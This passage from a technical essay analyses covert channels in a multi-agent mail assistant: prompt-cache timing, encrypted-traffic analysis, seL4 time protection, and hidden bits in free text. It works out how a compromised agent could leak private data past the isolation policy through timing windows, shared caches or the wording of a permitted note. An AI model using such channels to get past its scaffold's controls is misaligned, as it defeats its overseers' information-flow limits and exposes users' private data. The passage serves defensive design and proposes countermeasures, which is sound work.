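Some channels are hard to classify. In another of Young's examples, two processes share a disk. The first reads from position 140 or 160, and the second then requests positions 139 and 161. The disk serves the nearer request first, so the order of the replies reveals where the first process read. The second process doesn't need a clock, and a model that records the order of replies can include this channel.

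### What a model of the scaffold can include

| Quantity | Who can see it | Can a state-based model include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error text | The domain that receives the error | Yes, as a slot on that domain's read list |
| Whether the agent called a tool | The service behind the tool | Yes, because the call is an action |
| Usage and billing records | Anyone with access to the account | Yes, as a counter, but it is easy to forget |
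| Message size | The recipient and anyone watching the network | Yes, if the network counts as an observer, which it usually doesn't |
| Shared caches | Anyone who can time a request | The scaffold's own caches, but usually not the provider's or the processor's |
| Delay | Anyone waiting for a result | Usually not, because the model has no clock |

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, which Young describes, helps find the quantities in the upper rows. It lists the shared attributes and marks which operations can change each one and which can reveal it. An attribute can carry a secret only if it has both marks. For example, the number of tokens used this month has both if MAIL's calls raise it and WEB can look it up. Like a comparison of read and write lists, the method can't flag an attribute that nobody listed.

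If the formal model includes a clock that WEB can read, and MAIL's model call takes longer for some emails than for others, then MAIL's actions change what WEB can observe and local respect fails. The seL4 proof avoids this problem by relying on a fixed schedule and making the time visible to every partition. Sun and colleagues leave time out of their model.

### Prompt caches

Model providers often save the intermediate results of processing a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses them and the first word of the answer arrives sooner. If customers share this cache, one customer can test a guess about how another's prompt begins by sending the guess and timing the reply.

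Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters and asked for a single token in reply. They collected 250 response times after a "victim" account had just sent a prompt with the first 95% identical, and 250 without such a prompt. They reported caching only if a difference as large as the one between the two sets had less than a one in 10⁸ probability of arising by chance.

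"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache among all customers. Attempts to extract an unknown prompt word by word failed, because one extra cached token couldn't be detected reliably and each guess was itself added to the cache. The paper suggests that an attacker who knew the prompt's template might do better. After the results were reported, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

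A gateway can undo this fix. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that called them directly. When the same requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them under its own credentials, all three providers treated OpenRouter's customers as one organisation.

| Provider | Evidence of sharing between OpenRouter customers |
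|---|---|
| Groq | Usage data showed a cache hit rate of 100% |
| Fireworks | Response times differed, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| OpenAI | Usage data showed cache hits for 4.8% of requests |

The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond to Fahey's invitation to view it.

Two of these three results came from a field in the reply that gives the number of tokens read from the cache. That field is ordinary data, so a state-based model can include it and a scaffold can remove it before it reaches WEB, but the difference in speed would remain.

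Separating customers also doesn't separate MAIL from WEB if the scaffold calls both models through one account. MAIL could signal a bit by sending or not sending a prompt with an agreed beginning, if WEB could then send a prompt with the same beginning and time how soon the answer started. Gu and colleagues suggest that a company can set up separate organisations with a provider for groups of employees who are not allowed to share information. A developer could likewise set up separate organisations for MAIL and WEB.

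### The size and timing of encrypted replies

Encryption hides the content of a message but normally not its length. Many services send a reply in pieces as the model generates it, so someone watching the network sees the sizes of the pieces and the delays between them. Weiss and colleagues used the sizes to reconstruct 27% of assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

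In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. Their score combines the share of target conversations found with the share of flagged conversations that were correctly flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%.

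A real observer's target conversations would be much rarer than those in McDonald and Bar Or's test. They project that, for 17 models, an observer could find 5–20% of the targets without a false alarm even with 10,000 other conversations for every target. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test and advise reading it conservatively.

They told the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Others declined or didn't answer. The measurements all predate the repairs. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of a reply. McDonald and Bar Or tested this and two other countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

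| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of random length in each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra data |
| Five tokens in each piece | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears less smoothly |
| Fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Adding random text probably makes the attack impractical for now, though better classifiers could change that. Sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about four tokens at a time and were still among the most exposed.

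Agents produce more of this traffic because they call a model many times. *ANT* (2026) found bursts of traffic near the start of each step, where a step consists of calling the model, using a tool and reading the result. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) points out that recognising which agent someone uses can reveal facts about the person. For example, someone who uses an agent for diagnosing diseases may well be a doctor.

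In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as coding and contract analysis. They gave a classifier only the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets between the agents and their model. It identified the kind of task with about 85% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. When it had only one agent's traffic, its accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

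Without any information about sizes, the classifier still identified the task with 54–59% accuracy, so padding messages to equal length wouldn't hide it. The attack did have some advantages, because the task was always one of ten known kinds, the classifier knew where each run began and ended, and every agent used the same model. A classifier trained on teams with one structure and tested on teams with another reached only 52% accuracy.

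The mail assistant's policy does not include observers on the network. A complete table would include a NETWORK domain and allow MAIL to send to it, because MAIL's requests to a commercial model cross the network. The proof would then not limit what the size and timing of those requests reveal. Running the model on the user's computer would keep these requests off the network, but MAIL would still have to use the network to fetch mail.

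### Fixed schedules, padding and rate limits

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose *AgenticOS*, an operating system for agents that would apply several countermeasures against covert channels at the boundary between an agent and the outside world. It would hold requests and send them in fixed time windows, pad output to blocks of fixed size, restrict sensitive output to fixed formats, and limit the rate of requests. They say that these measures can't eliminate covert channels completely, and that waiting for a time window may add delay. The paper doesn't report measurements.

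Even with fixed time windows, an attacker can send information through the choice of window. Suppose WEB books the table as soon as CHECK releases a day, and the restaurant's site can detect which of 16 one-minute windows the request falls in. An attacker who controls MAIL can choose the window by delaying the answer. Each of the seven days can then be combined with any of the 16 windows, and a refusal adds one more outcome. One release therefore has 7 × 16 + 1 = 113 possible outcomes and can carry log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, instead of the 3 bits allowed by the seven days and a refusal alone.

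The developer can close this channel by having CHECK act exactly two minutes after the user's request and WEB act at a fixed time after that. If MAIL isn't ready, CHECK finds an empty draft, which counts as a refusal, so the limit is again 3 bits. Every booking now takes at least two minutes and fails if MAIL needs longer.

Hiding the pattern of a continuous stream of traffic adds more overhead. Researchers have long worked on this problem to conceal which websites people visit. The table lists the overhead of some of their defences, as reported in *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) and *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026).

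| Defence | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|
| BuFLO | More than 100% extra bandwidth |
| Tamaraw | 135% extra bandwidth and 78% extra delay on the Tor network |
| Walkie-Talkie | About 31% extra bandwidth |
| WTF-PAD | Under 60% extra bandwidth, but a later attack defeated it |
| NetShaper | Adjustable, but its mathematical guarantee weakens with each use |

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* argues that zero leakage is the wrong goal for such systems and recommends minimising leakage within a budget, such as 10% extra bandwidth. That is sensible for a browser or a chat service, but the connection between CHECK and WEB carries only one message per booking, so the scaffold can make the messages for all eight outcomes the same length with almost no overhead.

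Rate limits protect large secrets better than small ones. In the early 1990s, US government guidelines for secure systems allowed covert storage channels of up to 100 bits per second and required developers to describe any above 1 bit per second. Young calls these numbers hopelessly out of date. Even at 1 bit per second, a six-digit login code leaks in 20 seconds, while a 10-megabyte mailbox takes about two and a half years. For short secrets, the developer has to limit the total number of bits per task as well as the rate.

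Gu and colleagues expect a separate cache for each user to keep much of the benefit of a shared one, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. A provider could also delay replies from the cache so that they take as long as ordinary ones. Customers would lose the extra speed, but the provider would still save computing time.

### Time protection for seL4

Two domains on the same computer can also communicate through the processor's caches, which store recently used data for fast access. The receiver fills a cache with its own data. The sender then runs and either displaces some of that data or leaves it alone. When the receiver runs again, it can tell which the sender did by timing its memory accesses.

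The 2013 proof about seL4 doesn't cover leaks through timing. Murray and colleagues described one in which a partition makes a system call just before its turn ends, so the next partition's turn starts late. The kernel could refuse system calls near the end of a turn, but that would reduce performance. They argued that on ordinary hardware, developers could reduce the capacity of timing channels but not fully remove them.

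*Time Protection* proposed that operating systems should prevent such leaks as systematically as they protect memory, and tested a version of seL4 that does so. When this version switches domains, it wipes the caches and similar state inside the processor core, then waits until a fixed time has passed, long enough for the slowest possible wipe. It divides the larger caches outside the core by giving each domain memory that maps to a separate part of them, and it gives each domain its own copy of the kernel. According to Buckley and colleagues, this closed most of the channels with little overhead, but the x86 and Arm processors in the tests contained state that no instruction could wipe.

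Hardware researchers have since added an instruction, `fence.t`, that wipes this state on an open-source RISC-V core. It increased the chip area by 0.4% and took no longer than clearing the innermost data cache. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) extended the idea to a faster core that executes instructions out of order, where it reduced performance by 1.0%.

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof was possible for hardware that keeps to a suitable contract. Buckley and colleagues then proved a conditional theorem in Isabelle. Suppose that:

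- the kernel satisfies a version of seL4's confidentiality property that also covers which memory addresses it may touch;
- each step touches only addresses in the running domain's share of memory, apart from some global kernel data that receives special treatment;
- every switch between domains wipes, divides and waits as described.

Then the hardware state that a domain can observe while it runs doesn't depend on other domains' secrets.

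The proof had to deal with the refinement paradox because nobody outside the manufacturer knows the exact order in which a processor accesses memory. Murray and colleagues had removed visible open choices from the specification, but Buckley and colleagues couldn't remove this one, so they proved the theorem for every possible order of accesses within the permitted addresses. The theorem still holds for a more detailed program as long as that program touches no other addresses. They had to assume that the order depends only on hardware state the running domain may observe. This resembles the assumption that private data doesn't influence a language model's random input.

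The theorem also assumes that the hardware can wipe all state in the core within a known time, keep the divided caches separate, and wait until an exact moment. It covers a single core without hardware multithreading. It doesn't yet apply to seL4's C code, because Buckley and colleagues had made little progress repairing the refinement proofs when they published.

In one of these channels, a sender either makes a particular system call or does nothing, and a receiver times the same call. When measured with a shared kernel, the channel carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit per exchange, so leaking a login code would take at least 2,000 exchanges. With separate kernels, it carried 0.1 thousandths of a bit, which is no more than measurement noise.

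For an agent, the main gap is that the theorem covers only domains that are not allowed to communicate at all. When a domain sends a notification in seL4, the kernel writes to the receiver's memory, and the time this takes depends on the receiver's cached data, so the sender learns something about the receiver. In the mail assistant, WEB is allowed to send questions to MAIL, so each question could give WEB information that the policy forbids it to have. Making every send take the same amount of time wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the write also leaves traces in the core's caches. Buckley and colleagues leave this case to future work.

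Even a complete proof would cover only the computer that runs the kernel. It wouldn't cover the model provider's caches or the extra minute that MAIL's model takes to read a long email. The scaffold has to hide that delay with a fixed schedule.

### Free text across the boundary

A permitted message can carry hidden information even if a careful reviewer finds nothing wrong with it. A proof about the route messages take doesn't rule this out, and fixed schedules and padding don't affect it, because the information is in the message's content.

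If each word of a 200-word note could be any of 1,024 words, the note could leak 200 × 10 = 2,000 bits, enough for 100 login codes. Ordinary prose carries less, since most sequences of words make no sense, but a developer has no proof of a smaller limit when an attacker may control the model that writes the note. Fixing the time of a booking saves only 3.8 bits, which hardly matters by comparison. Any policy that lets free text from the private side cross the boundary therefore has this weakness, however strong its proof.

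The mail assistant can avoid it by having WEB's model write the note to the restaurant. The note can be any length, because the model's prompt contains nothing from the mail except the day. If the restaurant also needs to know about an allergy, CHECK can release one entry from a list of 64 standard phrases, which adds at most 6 bits.
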